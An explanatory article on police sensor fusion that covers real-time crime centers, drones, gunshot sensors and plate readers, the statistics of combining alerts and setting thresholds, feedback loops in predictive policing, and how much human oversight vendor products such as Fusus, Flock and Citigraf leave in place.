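# Human Oversight and Accountability in AI-Driven Police Sensor Fusion

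## What is police sensor fusion, and which decisions does it affect?

Police sensor fusion is the use of software to combine data from several sensors and records into one estimate of what is happening or who is involved. The sensors include street cameras, license plate readers, drones and microphones that detect gunfire. The records include emergency calls, vehicle registrations and criminal histories. In the United States, much of this work happens in real-time crime centers, which are police units that bring live feeds and records together. The software affects decisions that witnesses, dispatchers and officers once made, such as which car to look for and where to point a camera.

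San Francisco police used most of these tools together after a shooting on July 23, 2026. According to the department's news release (SFPD, 2026), a woman called 911 to say that someone had just shot out her car window and fled in a yellow vehicle. She had taken a video that showed the license plate. The department sent a drone to look for the car, while officers in its Real Time Investigation Center used the city's plate readers to work out its last known direction of travel. A patrol sergeant found the car in a nearby parking lot. The drone kept it in view while officers planned their approach, and they detained a man matching the shooter's description when he walked toward the car. They found a handgun near the car and arrested him on charges including attempted murder.

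That case began with a phone call, but a gunshot sensor can start the same sequence. NYPD's *ShotSpotter* (2026) describes the best-known system, ShotSpotter, as acoustic sensors that alert the department's staff to "possible gunfire incidents". The sensors pick up a bang, a computer locates it and a human reviewer confirms it as gunfire, all within about 60 seconds, according to the manufacturer's *ShotSpotter and Drone as First Responder Inside Omaha PD's Real-World Integration* (SoundThinking, 2026). A customer story from the company (SoundThinking, 2026) reports that police in Cincinnati sent out a drone within seconds of such an alert in January 2026. The drone filmed two people running from a vehicle, and its operator kept one of them, who was limping, in sight.

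A license plate reader photographs passing cars, logs the time and place, and checks each plate against lists of wanted vehicles. On August 22, 2024, San Francisco's readers alerted officers to a red Hyundai. CBS News' *Drone captures auto burglary along San Francisco Embarcadero, suspects' arrest* identified it as a suspect vehicle in a break-in from the day before. A drone filmed a new burglary and followed the car through the city. Officers then disabled the car and arrested three people, according to the City of San Francisco.

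*Real-Time Crime Centers*, a federally funded guide from the Criminal Justice Technology Testing and Evaluation Center, lists other, less conspicuous inputs, including dispatch software, live audio from 911 calls, GPS positions of patrol cars, and cameras ranging from officers' body-worn devices to those of private businesses. Staff can also look up driver records, earlier calls to an address, and social media. Video analytics software lets an analyst search footage, for example for every red truck in a given hour.

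### Displaying, fusing and tasking

Fusion software connects information from these feeds and offers a conclusion, for example that a particular car was probably at a shooting. A crime center can have all of the feeds without fusing them. Integration software, as the Criminal Justice Technology Testing and Evaluation Center describes it, puts dispatch calls, camera views and plate alerts into one application, usually a map, but the analyst still has to notice that a car on camera matches a plate alert.

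Tasking is the decision about where a sensor, drone or officer goes next. A person or a program can make it, and it doesn't require fusion. In *Drone as First Responder*, Las Vegas police lieutenant Saggiomo (2026) showed state officials how a gunshot alert puts a marker on the drone pilot's map. The pilot decides what to do about it. Some integration software automates tasking with a simple rule based on a single input, turning on every camera within a set radius of a gunshot.

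Official uses of the term "sensor fusion" have tended to cover both merging data and acting on the result. The National Institute of Justice (NIJ), the research arm of the US Justice Department, defined sensor fusion in *Expert Panel Creates Investment Road Map* (2019) as ways to merge multiple data streams intelligently. One of its examples was a system that aims nearby cameras at an officer whose body sensors indicate stress. In that example, merging the data yields an estimate that the officer may be in trouble, and aiming the cameras is an action based on that estimate. The distinction is useful because a department can accept the estimate from a machine and still reserve the action for a person.

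Police fused information by hand long before they had software for it, for example by comparing a witness statement with a parking ticket. *Data Fusion & Surveillance*, a guide from the ethics institute Carnegie Council, argues that automation changes the scale. Police never had the resources to track everyone they suspected, but with software, tracking takes few resources. The guide also warns that each new data point adds possible false connections.

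### The chain of decisions

There are roughly seven decisions between a noise in the street and an arrest. Not every case involves all of them, and the order can vary.

| Step | What someone has to decide | Who has traditionally decided | Where software can enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Has something happened that deserves attention? | A caller or a passing officer | Gunshot sensors, plate readers and video analytics raise alerts |
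| Link | Which person or vehicle is involved? | A witness, officer or detective | Plate and video searches propose a match |
| Score | How urgent or suspicious is it? | A call taker, dispatcher or officer | A program assigns a score and compares it with a threshold |
| Direct a sensor | Where should a camera or drone look? | A camera operator or pilot | Cameras turn, or a drone takes off, on an alert |
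| Send officers | Who goes, and how fast? | A dispatcher or supervisor | Alerts go straight to patrol cars |
| Stop | Are there grounds to hold this person briefly? | The officer on the scene | Alerts and video supply the grounds |
| Arrest | Is there probable cause? | An officer, or a judge who issues a warrant | Footage and matches become evidence |

People have traditionally made the decisions at each of these steps, with a few old exceptions at the first, such as burglar alarms. They still make many of the decisions at the middle steps. For example, according to another San Francisco release, SFPD (2026), crime center staff saw on July 29, 2026 that a car they connected with several burglaries was entering the city, sent a drone after it and alerted plainclothes officers.

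The link step is easy to overlook. A gunshot sensor locates a sound but does not identify a person or car. In Bakersfield, California, police responding to an alert at 3:46 one morning stopped a car that someone had seen leaving the area. They found a stolen, loaded handgun and drugs, and arrested the driver, but 23ABC's *ShotSpotter activation leads arrest for possession of firearm and narcotics* reported that police could not establish whether he had fired the shots. The sensor supplied only a place and a time, and the driver was linked to the gunfire only because he had been there.

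People, not programs, made the stops and arrests in these cases, but software can influence a stop well before an officer makes it because the officer often acts on information from others. ABC7 News' *SFPD credits surveillance drones with aiding crime decline* describes a demonstration in which a San Francisco drone operator followed a minivan that a caller had reported stolen. When the driver parked, undercover officers moved in, relying on descriptions from the center. If an earlier step introduces an error, the officer making the stop may have little chance to notice it.

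The chain can also end before any officers go, based on what a drone pilot sees. In Las Vegas, for example, a pilot may fly a drone to a convenience store, find that the person causing a disturbance has gone, and tell the patrol supervisor, who cancels the call. In the webinar *Inside LVMPD's Multi-drone DFR Operations*, the drone's manufacturer, Skydio, counted more than 490 calls that the city's drone unit had cleared this way during part of 2026.

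### Degrees of human involvement

Engineers and lawyers sort these arrangements by what the person does. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action before it happens. With a human on the loop, the system acts on its own while a person watches and can intervene. Under full automation, the system acts without anyone having to approve or watch.

One drone flight can involve more than one of these. Joseph Russie, the lead pilot in Las Vegas, said in the Skydio webinar that he watches calls arrive and often launches before the dispatcher has broadcast them. He is in the loop at launch, because the drone stays in its dock until he picks a call. He is on the loop during the flight home, when the drone steers itself around buildings and lands alone while he is busy with a second drone and keeps "a loose eye on it".

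Some departments also want drones to launch without a human decision. In Pueblo, Colorado, a gunshot alert will launch a drone automatically once the system is fully operational, according to SoundThinking's *How Pueblo PD Uses ShotSpotter and BRINC Drone Integration*. A project in Montevideo, Uruguay, ties automated drone dispatch to a citywide detection system, DroneDJ (2026) reported. Such a launch is on the loop if someone is watching and can call the drone back, and fully automatic otherwise. The phrase "automatic launch" doesn't specify which. A clearer case of full automation is already common. A plate reader can send a live alert directly to patrol officers without an analyst checking it first, which leaves the next human judgment to an officer on the street.

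In 2019 the National Institute of Justice expected that people would still decide how to respond to alerts. Pueblo and Montevideo plan to let software respond by sending a drone, though neither plan lets software decide to stop anyone.

Oversight and accountability are different, though people often use the words as synonyms. Oversight is the work of preventing or correcting errors, as when an analyst sees that a plate reader has mistaken an 8 for a B and cancels the alert. Accountability is the duty to explain errors and answer for them. It requires a record of what the system reported and who acted on it, and someone with the power to demand an explanation. A department can have either without the other. If the analyst cancels the bad alert without recording it, nobody learns how often the plate reader fails. A department might also log every step of a wrongful stop that no one was in a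 position to prevent.

The distinction came up when Las Vegas police opened a rooftop drone port in early 2026. Assistant Sheriff Dori Koren said that the department logs and audits every flight (Horwath, 2026, *Photos*). Athar Haseebullah, who directs the American Civil Liberties Union of Nevada, objected that the public was being asked to trust the police with the data. An internal log may help supervisors correct mistakes, but it does less for accountability if the people under surveillance cannot see it or have it examined. The expert panel NIJ convened wanted an audit trail explaining why the system had shown an officer a given piece of information.

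### Origin and spread of real-time crime centers

New York City opened the first real-time crime center in 2005. Police1's *At NYPD's real time crime center, the future of policing has arrived* traces the idea partly to London's "Ring of Steel", the cameras installed around the financial district after Irish Republican Army bombings in the 1990s. The other model was the fusion center, a state or regional office that shares intelligence about national security threats. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, New York officials wanted something similar for local crime, and the police department built a data warehouse and a search engine with access to 35 sources. The project cost $11 million, which Police1 attributes to a grant from the New York City Police Foundation, while the Criminal Justice Technology Testing and Evaluation Center also lists the mayor's budget and federal funds. A facial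 identification unit followed in 2011, and a team that identifies vehicles from partial plates and video was added in 2017.

Other cities copied the model, slowly at first. By November 2020, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, had found more than 80 centers in 29 states (*Surveillance Compounded*, 2020). They ranged in size from Albuquerque's, with a few hundred cameras, to Atlanta's, with more than 12,000. But Fresno, California, stopped live operations in 2020 because of the cost.

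The usual figure today, about 300 centers, comes from the National Real-Time Crime Center Association, the field's professional body, while EFF counts about 150. A correction to Center for Humane Technology's podcast episode *Flock is Just the Beginning* (2026) notes that the larger number is disputed. The counts differ partly because a "center" can mean one analyst with database access or a round-the-clock floor of fifty people. They may also differ because some centers are not widely known. EFF discovered Denver's center through a job advertisement, when local officials and news organizations did not know it existed, so EFF's count is probably low.

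The name can also mislead because, as EFF points out, many centers mine old data to predict where crime might occur. Much of the daily work is simpler than live tracking or prediction. The center in Ogden, Utah, handled about 5,000 requests in 2023, most of which were routine information requests from officers, detectives and other agencies.

Drones are the newest addition to police sensor fusion. A department needs a waiver from the Federal Aviation Administration to fly one beyond the pilot's sight, and EFF (2026) found that the agency issued more of these waivers between April 2025 and February 2026 than in the previous seven years combined.

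### Why police want fusion

The first reason is that there is too much video for people to watch. Field observations cited by NIJ found that one person can monitor at most ten screens, and those only superficially. A person can watch only one feed closely at a time, and their attention fades as the shift goes on. At ten screens each, Atlanta's 12,000 cameras would need 1,200 people watching at once.

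Departments are also short of staff. Winston-Salem, North Carolina, set up its center in 2021 to fill gaps left by more than 125 vacant officer positions. San Francisco's mayor called that city's center a "force multiplier" while the department was still trying to reach full strength (SFPD, *San Francisco Police Department Real-Time Investigation Center*, 2025). Another reason the department gives is that a drone can follow a car from a distance, which avoids a high-speed chase.

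Drones can also reach a scene faster than patrol cars. Las Vegas police receive roughly two and a half million calls a year and take 7.7 minutes on average to respond. Russie said a drone needs about three minutes to reach the edge of its range, and often under 30 seconds for closer calls. Saggiomo reported that drones arrive before patrol cars nearly 70% of the time. Russie thinks this figure understates their speed because it includes calls where officers requested a drone only after arriving themselves.

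Gunshot sensors can prompt a police response when nobody has called 911. In Pueblo, only 17% of more than 3,300 alerts over two years came with a 911 call, according to a SoundThinking (2026) webinar notice. The company presents this as an information gap that drones can fill, but some of the alerts may not have been gunfire. The percentage alone is not enough to tell.

Putting everything on one screen does not always save effort. Police in Modesto, California, found that their integration software added a six-second delay whenever they moved a camera, and experienced staff went back to switching between the separate systems by hand. Drones also strain staffing. Russie said his unit would fly twice as much with twice the people, and that some of his civilian pilots were getting worn out.

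Skydio ran a simulation on about 500,000 Las Vegas-area calls to see how much adding drones would help. With 15 docks, the boxes from which drones launch, a drone could reach about 1.3% of the calls within two minutes. That rose to 11.2% with 44 docks and 64% with 168. The company's presenter said that giving each dock its own operator would be basically impossible with 44 docks. Skydio proposes having each pilot manage several aircraft while software does more of the flying, although Russie insisted that one person cannot properly watch two active scenes.

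## How does the software combine sensors and choose what to watch next?

Software that lets one pilot manage several drones has to do some of the watching and choosing for the pilot. It detects something, links readings that concern the same person or car, computes a score, compares that score with a threshold, and chooses a task for a sensor. The most detailed public accounts of these steps come from research on traffic, robotics and target tracking, and police products may work differently.

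### Detection and association

Detection turns a raw signal into a report that something is there. *Video Analytics and Fourth Amendment Vision*, a law review article about cameras in real-time crime centers, describes it as pattern matching. The software finds an object's edges from the contrast between light and dark pixels and compares them with patterns from labeled training images. Plate readers recognize letters and digits in much the same way. Police can program alerts for an object, such as a gun, or for an unusual event, such as movement in an empty park at 2 a.m. Behavior is harder to classify because distinguishing an assault from a bear hug requires context.

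Association means deciding that two readings concern the same person or car. A legible plate makes this fairly easy. Without one, the software has to rely on appearance and timing. *Edge Assisted Multi-Camera Vehicle Tracking Framework for Real-Time and Scalable Deployment* (Lin, Lockyer and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this for traffic cameras and lists tracking suspect vehicles as a possible use.

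A detector in their system draws a box around each vehicle in each video frame. A tracker joins the boxes into a short path through one camera's view, called a tracklet. A neural network then converts pictures of the vehicle into 2,048 numbers that describe its appearance. Separately, the system learns where cars leave one camera's view, where they enter the next, and how long the trip usually takes. For every possible pair of tracklets from neighboring cameras, it computes a cost:

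cost = δ × (1 − similarity in appearance) − ε × (likelihood of the travel time)

The designers choose the weights δ and ε. The program accepts the pairs with the lowest scores first, uses each tracklet only once per pair of cameras, and rejects any pair whose score is above a preset limit.

Two white vans of the same model, a few seconds apart, would get nearly the same matching scores. Lin and colleagues note that even people have trouble telling such vehicles apart. *A Robust Deep Networks based Multi-Object Multi-Camera Tracking System* (Zaman, Bajwa and colleagues, 2025) reports a test on six city cameras without plate data, in which the system scored 0.83 out of 1 on a standard measure of how consistently a tracker keeps the right identity on each vehicle. A wrong link matters more in police work than in traffic counting, because it gives the wrong van the other's history, and every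 later step builds on that error.

### Rules and learned models

The simplest way to score the result is a hand-written rule, such as the one that turns on every camera near a gunshot. A rule can also add points, for example two for a car on a certain route and three for a car that has passed the same shop four times. Police in the Dutch city of Roermond gave passing cars a risk score. Anyone can read a hand-written rule and check whether the software followed it. But the points are somebody's guess about how much each fact matters, and the rule covers only situations its author thought of.

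A learned model gets its weights from examples instead. The newest kind in surveillance is the vision-language model, which engineers train on both images and text so that it can answer written questions about a picture. In *VESSI*, Cavasin, Tedeschi and colleagues (2026) tested four of these models on 950 surveillance videos from 13 categories, such as burglary and arson. They took one frame per second and asked the model a yes-or-no question about each, in three wordings. The plainest was "Do you see an act of fighting in the frame?" A yes sent the frame to a human reviewer. An answer that was neither yes nor no counted as unclear and raised no alert.

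The most reliable model flagged something in more than 66% of the videos and cut review time by more than 85%, but the question always named the video's category. An analyst watching a live street doesn't know in advance whether to ask about fighting or arson, and asking about everything gives the model more chances to be wrong. The researchers chose small models that a department could run on modest hardware, though, and larger ones may well do better.

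These models also let police search video by description. *SOVABench* (Rabasseda, Nasrollahi and colleagues, 2026) tested a method in which a model writes a description of each clip and a second program converts every sentence into numbers. Two clips count as similar if any sentence from one closely matches any sentence from the other, so a single shared detail is enough. An analyst's typed description could take the place of one of the clips. *SOVABench* also found that models available around the start of 2026 had trouble distinguishing opposite actions, such as loading and unloading a vehicle, which could matter a great deal in a burglary investigation.

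Estimating the probability that a particular car was involved in an offense requires knowing how often the rule or model is right, how often it is wrong, and how rare cars involved in offenses are. A rule's points or a model's "yes" does not give that probability on its own.

### Combining signals with Bayes' rule

Bayesian fusion uses those three facts. It is easiest to write in odds, which compare the number of cases where something is true with the number where it is false:

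posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of signal 1 × likelihood ratio of signal 2

The prior odds are the odds before any signal, and the posterior odds are the odds afterward. A signal's likelihood ratio is the share of true cases in which it fires divided by the share of false cases in which it does. A ratio of 1 means the signal carries no information.

The multiplication is valid only if the signals are conditionally independent. Among cars linked to an offense, one signal firing must not change the probability that the other fires, and the same must hold among cars not linked to one.

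Suppose 100,000 cars pass a city's cameras and 100 of them are linked to an offense. One program raises a "route alert" when a car's movements resemble those in past cases. It catches 90% of the linked cars and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Another program raises a "records alert" when a car or its owner appears often in police files. It catches 60% of the linked cars and also wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

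The prior odds are 100 to 99,900, or 1 to 999. The likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.05 = 18 for the route alert and 0.60 / 0.05 = 12 for the records alert. If the alerts are independent, the posterior odds for a car that sets off both are 18 × 12 = 216 to 999, a probability of 17.8%.

Counting cars gives the same answer. Both alerts fire on 54 of the 100 linked cars (90% of 60%) and on about 250 of the others (5% of 5%). The precision, or the share of double alerts that are correct, is therefore 54 out of roughly 304. Even in the favorable case, more than four in five double alerts point to the wrong car, because so few cars are linked to an offense.

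Now suppose the records alert adds no information once the route alert has fired. Among cars with a route alert, it fires on 60% of those linked to an offense and 60% of those that are not. Both alerts still fire on 54 linked cars, but they now also fire on 2,997 others, so precision drops to 1.8%.

| Cars flagged by | Linked to an offense | Not linked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route alert alone | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |
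| Both alerts, if independent | 54 | about 250 | 17.8% |
| Both alerts, if the second adds nothing | 54 | 2,997 | 1.8% |

Each alert on its own is as accurate in the last row as in the row above it. The records alert still catches 60 linked cars and wrongly flags 4,995 others, but the route alert now also wrongly flags most of those 4,995. To detect this overlap, a department would have to count how often both programs are wrong about the same car, because testing each program separately would not reveal it.

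Real systems probably fall between these extremes. If the records alert fired on 20% of the unconnected cars that already had a route alert, the precision would be about 5%. The correct formula uses the second signal's likelihood ratio, measured only among cars where the first signal has already fired. Measuring this ratio takes more data than measuring each signal alone.

### Why separate signals make the same mistakes

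Signals tend to fail together when they depend on the same source. In the example, if police had patrolled one district heavily for years, cars from that district would appear more often in police files. Their usual routes would also resemble those in past cases, so both alerts would flag the same commuters.

Eleni Manis, research director of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, said at a Carnegie Council panel that a predictive tool might combine past arrests, gunshot sensor alerts and known gang locations. These look like many independent data points, but Manis said they all reflect a history of policing the same neighborhoods. She also gave the example of gang databases, where a teenager's hat, address and friends can seem to add up to evidence of gang membership even when each has an innocent explanation.

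Roboticists call this problem double counting. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, gives three causes: the streams share a source of noise, they reuse the same map or prior assumption, or one already includes measurements from the other. Each has a plausible police equivalent. Heavy rain can blur two cameras at once. Two plate readers can check the same outdated list of stolen cars. An analyst can write a note because of a gunshot alert, and the software can then count the note and the alert as two pieces of evidence.

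Sharing between agencies can make the problem worse. *State Estimation* (2026) describes circular reasoning between two robots that take turns sending each other their estimates, each treating the other's message as new information. The same could happen between two police departments if one flagged a car, the other copied the flag, and the first department's software counted the copy as confirmation.

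Covariance intersection is one cautious way to combine estimates whose overlap is unknown. It takes a weighted average of the information in the estimates instead of adding it up. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) gives the example of two estimates that each have a variance, or expected squared error, of 1. Treating them as independent gives a combined variance of 0.5, but if they have exactly the same error, the true variance is still 1. Covariance intersection gives a variance of 1 in this case, but it also loses some real improvement when the estimates are independent.

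That method suits quantities such as a car's position and doesn't apply directly to yes-or-no alerts. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* also recommends a simpler method, comparing the errors a system predicts with the errors it makes. A department could do this by following up a sample of double alerts. If the software predicts that 18% are correct but only 2% are, the signals probably overlap.

### Setting the threshold

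A score leads to an alert only when it passes a threshold. In the car example, a department could alert officers when either program flags a car or only when both do. If the signals are independent, the "either" rule catches 96 of the 100 linked cars and flags about 9,740 others, while the "both" rule catches 54 and flags about 250 others. Requiring both therefore misses 42 more linked cars but wrongly flags about 9,490 fewer drivers.

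Engineering can't settle which rule is better, because the answer depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If missing a linked car is 10 times as bad as flagging an unconnected one, it makes sense to raise an alert when the probability of a link is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. A double alert exceeds that threshold if the signals are independent (17.8%) but does not if the second adds nothing (1.8%). If missing a linked car is 100 times as bad, the threshold falls to about 1%, and the double alert exceeds it in both cases.

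These weights should depend on what happens after the alert. A wrong alert does little harm if it only makes an analyst check a plate, but it can do a lot if it leads to an armed stop. A single threshold for both uses would be too strict for plate checks or too loose for armed stops.

### Deciding where to look next

The research field behind tasking is called sensor management, which *GOSPA-Driven Non-Myopic Multi-Sensor Management with Multi-Bernoulli Filtering* (2025) defines as "the dynamic retasking of agile sensors to achieve an operational objective". The usual approach treats it as an optimization. For every available action, the software estimates how useful the result would be, subtracts what the action would cost, and picks the action with the highest total:

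best action = the action with the highest (expected value − expected cost)

The software might turn a camera, launch a drone, keep following the same car or do nothing. A short-sighted planner considers only the next step, while a longer-term planner also considers later ones, such as whether a drone following a car now will have a flat battery when the next call comes in. *An analysis on metric-driven multi-target sensor management* (2021) describes a balance between exploration (looking for targets nobody has found yet), exploitation (keeping track of known ones) and the cost of sensing. Some planners also reward a sensor for reducing uncertainty, so a camera may turn toward a person because the system has little information about them, even if nothing suggests that they did anything wrong.

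A planner can leave out important effects, including those on the person being watched. *POMDP Structural Results for Controlled Sensing* (2017) splits the cost of an action into the cost of using the sensor and the loss from inaccurate results, and neither part includes the effect on that person. Research on patrol planning has often had a similar gap. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) review patrol planners in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, and most of these planners reward things like fast responses, good coverage and officers being present where crime occurs. One exception rewards even coverage across a city, but this still doesn't measure the burden on residents.

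An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose the software assigns 100 points to finding a linked car and subtracts 5 for a drone flight. If a car has a 17.8% chance of being linked, the flight has an expected value of 17.8 − 5 = 12.8 points, so the software launches the drone. If the software also subtracts 20 points for following an unconnected driver, the 82.2% chance of doing so adds an expected penalty of about 16.4 points. The total falls to −3.6, and the software does not launch the drone. Overlapping signals would also change the decision. If the true probability were 1.8%, the flight would have an expected value of −3.2 points even without the intrusion penalty.

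Designers can make the software weigh intrusion on privacy when it plans. *Advanced Algorithms for Autonomous Guidance of Solar-powered UAVs* (2024) describes a drone planner that looks for the route with the lowest risk of violating privacy. It makes only the most sensitive areas no-fly zones and assigns a risk to flying over the others, because banning every sensitive area could leave no usable route. This protects people along the route but would do less for the person a police drone is following. That person's privacy would need a separate term in the planner's calculation, and somebody would have to choose how much weight to give it.

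### Feedback loops

Tasking also affects the data the system uses later. A sensor records more incidents in the places it watches. If the software treats those records as a fair sample of where crime happens, it may keep sending the sensor back to the same places. The best-known studies of this effect concern predictive policing, which uses past crime data to decide where officers should patrol.

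In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) applied a published algorithm from the company PredPol to drug crime records from Oakland, California. They compared the results with an estimate of actual drug use, based on a national health survey and a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest. The algorithm mostly flagged places that already appeared too often in police records. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents.

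Lum and Isaac then simulated the loop. For each day of 2011, they increased the number of crimes observed in targeted places by 20% and fed the additional crimes back into the algorithm. The gap in predicted crime between targeted places and the rest of the city grew.

Lum answered several objections to the study in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group. One was that people don't always use drugs where they live, so the estimate of actual drug use could be wrong. Lum replied that most use happens indoors and that the feedback result doesn't depend on the estimate. Another was that PredPol did not predict drug crime. Lum said the study used drug crime because health surveys offered an independent comparison, and that its argument was not specific to PredPol. The Markup (2021) pointed out that the study also did not use predictions the company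 had made for police. I would give the simulation limited weight because its 20% figure was an assumption, not a measurement of what patrols find.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains the effect with a mathematical model of an urn containing red and black balls, one color for each of two neighborhoods. Each day, the color of a randomly drawn ball determines where the only officer goes. The ball goes back in the urn, and if the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same color goes in with it. The neighborhood without an officer adds no balls.

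If an officer has a 10% chance of finding crime in one neighborhood and an 11% chance in the other, a fair split would give the first about 48% of the patrols, but in the model it eventually gets none. Even if the two rates are identical, the patrols settle at a random split that depends on how many balls of each color were in the urn at the start, so police cannot learn from the data that the rates are the same.

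Residents' reports weaken the loop, because people can call the police from places where there is no officer. With the 10% and 11% rates in Ensign and colleagues' equation, the first neighborhood gets 46.4% of patrols if reports make up half the weight of the data, which is close to its fair share of 47.6%. If reports make up only a tenth, it gets 37.6%. The problem's severity therefore depends heavily on how much of the data comes from police activity.

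Ensign and colleagues also proposed a correction that discards more of the incidents officers discover in places they visit often. If 90% of patrols go to one neighborhood, the system ignores 90% of the crimes officers discover there and 10% of those they discover in the other. In simulations with the Oakland data, this brought patrols back to roughly the right split. But the model has only two neighborhoods and keeps only a count of crimes. It also assumes that reports and discoveries reflect the true crime rates. The researchers acknowledge that the correction might fail without this assumption, which there is good reason to doubt. In a simulation of Bogotá cited by Semsar and colleagues, forecasts based on victims' reports missed crime in districts where fewer victims went to the police.

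Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore. PredPol's algorithm was usually fairer and more accurate than hot spots policing, the older practice of sending officers to places with many recent crimes, but its bias also tended to grow faster. The algorithm shifted patrols toward Black neighborhoods when it used records of aggravated assault, and toward white neighborhoods in most scenarios when it used records of all crimes.

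There is less evidence from real deployments. Semsar and colleagues describe a randomized trial that found no significant racial difference in arrests between days when an algorithm chose the patrol areas and days when human analysts did. The trial did not examine the effects of long-term use, when a feedback loop would cause most of its harm.

These studies model patrols, but the same mechanism could operate in networks of cameras and drones. A drone that flies to a gunshot alert may film an unrelated offense, which then enters the records for that block. Gunshot sensors don't need an officer nearby, but they detect sounds only where police have installed them. In Pueblo, where few gunshot alerts came with a 911 call, residents' reports would provide only a weak check on the sensor data.

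### The choices behind the score

Many of the decisions that determine whom the software flags, including the choice of inputs, happen before it processes any live signals. PredPol told The Markup that its algorithm did not use race, but the Baltimore study shows that choosing which crimes to count can change which neighborhoods get more patrols.

The choice of labels also affects what the software flags. Zhou, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Multi-Robot Ground Video Sensemaking with Public Safety Professionals*, worked with police to build a tool that flags events in video from patrol robots. They drew candidate events from 13,234 campus crime records and ten video datasets, and removed those that a robot's camera couldn't show or that would be impractical to act out. Five police professionals then reviewed the candidates, which led to a list of 38 events. One of the categories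 was "Suspicious or Unusual Behavior", and people who live on the patrolled streets might disagree with the police about what counts as unusual. A process like this also favors offenses that are visible outdoors and would leave out fraud and wage theft.

Thresholds can reflect an engineer's priorities as well as a police chief's. Lin and colleagues set strict limits for joining broken tracks from the same camera, because a wrong join permanently corrupts a vehicle's history, while a missed join does less harm. That is sensible for a traffic system, but a police department looking for a kidnapped child might accept many more wrong joins, as long as someone checked them before officers stopped a car.

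The easiest design choice to miss is which harms the software counts, because a harm can be left out without anyone deciding to exclude it. If the planner has no term for intrusion, intrusion has a weight of zero. To find out whether that was deliberate, a city would need to ask the vendor what the software optimizes, who set the weights, and whether the department can change them.

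## Which surveillance decisions have police already automated?

Police have automated the early steps of the decision chain much more than the later ones. License plate alerts are routine, but software that sends a drone without a person deciding to is much rarer, and most examples are trials, plans or advertisements. Much of the public information about these products comes from their vendors, who may advertise a step as automatic when their customers still leave it to a person.

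### Search and display

The least automated products respond only when a person asks a question. One of the best known is Fusus, from Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras. KQED's *Flock Is Catching Flak*, an NPR report from October 2026, compares Fusus to the brain of a crime center. Like other integration software, Fusus puts its feeds on one live map.

Stanford Law School's *Charley Moore* (2026) records a talk in which Moore, an Axon product manager, explained how Fusus works. A palm-sized box called a core connects a building's existing cameras to Fusus and analyzes their video, even if the cameras have no analytics of their own. Police can then search for a blue vehicle or a shirt of a certain color. Moore said Fusus does not offer facial recognition.

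Moore's main example was a hit-and-run. The victims gave officers a picture of the car showing its plate. Officers entered the plate, and the software listed the places where the city's readers had recorded it. They opened the feed from a traffic camera near the latest location, saw the car turn into a parking lot and sent a patrol, all within 20 minutes of the first call. The software found the sightings, but people chose which plate to search, checked the video and decided to send a patrol.

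In another of Moore's examples, police in the Bahamas received a gunshot alert in Fusus and pulled up every camera within a mile. They noticed a white Honda running a red light behind the victim's vehicle, read its plate, sent a photo to patrols and arrested a suspect within an hour or two. A person made the link in this case, after a traffic violation near the shooting drew attention to the car. Both examples are successes that Axon chose to present, so they show how the product works but not how often such links are wrong.

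Even software that only displays video can lead to a lot of surveillance. According to audit logs that Gizmodo obtained, police in Toledo, Ohio, spent 3,822 hours between January 1 and October 8, 2024, watching live streams from 23 cameras at one subsidized housing complex, or about 13.5 hours a day. People decided to watch those cameras, and the Fusus software made it easy. Police in Lawrence, Kansas, told the Lawrence Journal-World that they did not intend to monitor businesses constantly, and their policy rules out live streams from cameras at private homes.

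Flock Safety, the most prominent US seller of plate readers, offers a competing platform. The American Civil Liberties Union's (ACLU) *Surveillance, Profits, and the Police* (Stanley and Yu, 2026) describes both companies as trying to become the "operating system" of police departments. Flock's platform combines plate readings, video, audio, drones and 911 calls. Police can search each plate record for 30 days, and Flock plans to connect the system to commercial data brokers that look up people, which would make it easier for an officer to get from a passing car to personal information about its owner. As of August 2026, Flock had roughly 120,000 cameras nationwide and contracts with about 7,000 agencies, though WHYY's *The surveillance state got creepier* reported that some departments were leaving.

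Citigraf goes further by proposing leads that nobody specifically asked for. The Canadian company Genetec developed it after Chicago police hired the firm in 2016 to help with an overload of data. Its "correlation engine" searches police records and live sensor feeds for connections to an incident. In a 2019 demonstration, a Genetec manager selected a reported assault on a map and clicked "Investigate". Within seconds, the software listed similar emergency calls, cars that sensors had detected speeding away, and cameras that might have recorded the attack. It also listed people with past arrests for violent crimes in the neighborhood and the home addresses of parolees living nearby.

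Genetec's Citigraf software selects the names on a list that an officer reads on the way to an assault, and the officer decides what to do with the list. It can include a parolee who lives nearby but who, unlike the driver of a car speeding away, may have no connection to the assault. Genetec has said that "many cities" use Citigraf, without showing how often their officers rely on these suggestions.

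### Alerts that run continuously

Police can automate a search by having software run it continuously. Axon advertises this option for Fusus, in which a user sets search terms and receives an alert when a match appears on any camera in a chosen area. Plate readers do the same with lists of wanted vehicles, known as hotlists. People still choose which vehicles the software looks for. Flock spokesman Josh Thomas said on WGBH that police add the plates of people with outstanding warrants, hit-and-run suspects and missing people.

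Vendors now also promote software that examines plate records for "suspicious" patterns of movement, according to Stanley and Yu. This automates a more important decision, because the software selects drivers whom no officer had named. The Dutch risk score for passing cars worked this way, and some police systems have scored whole populations.

Other alerts respond to what people are doing. Axon announced Vision in April 2026. It analyzes live camera feeds for fights, unauthorized access, medical emergencies and other activities the police department selects. According to Axon (2026), Vision does not identify individuals, and a person must review every alert before anyone acts on it. Axon did not name any department using Vision when it announced the product.

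The timing of that review seems to depend on the alert. Axon says in *See what matters sooner* that trained reviewers check lower-confidence detections before operators receive them, which implies that operators are the first people to see higher-confidence ones. Axon also promises that a supervisor will sign off on "higher-impact" alerts. Higher-confidence detections can still be wrong, and an operator who assumes that someone has already checked an alert could be mistaken.

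### Live facial recognition in New Orleans

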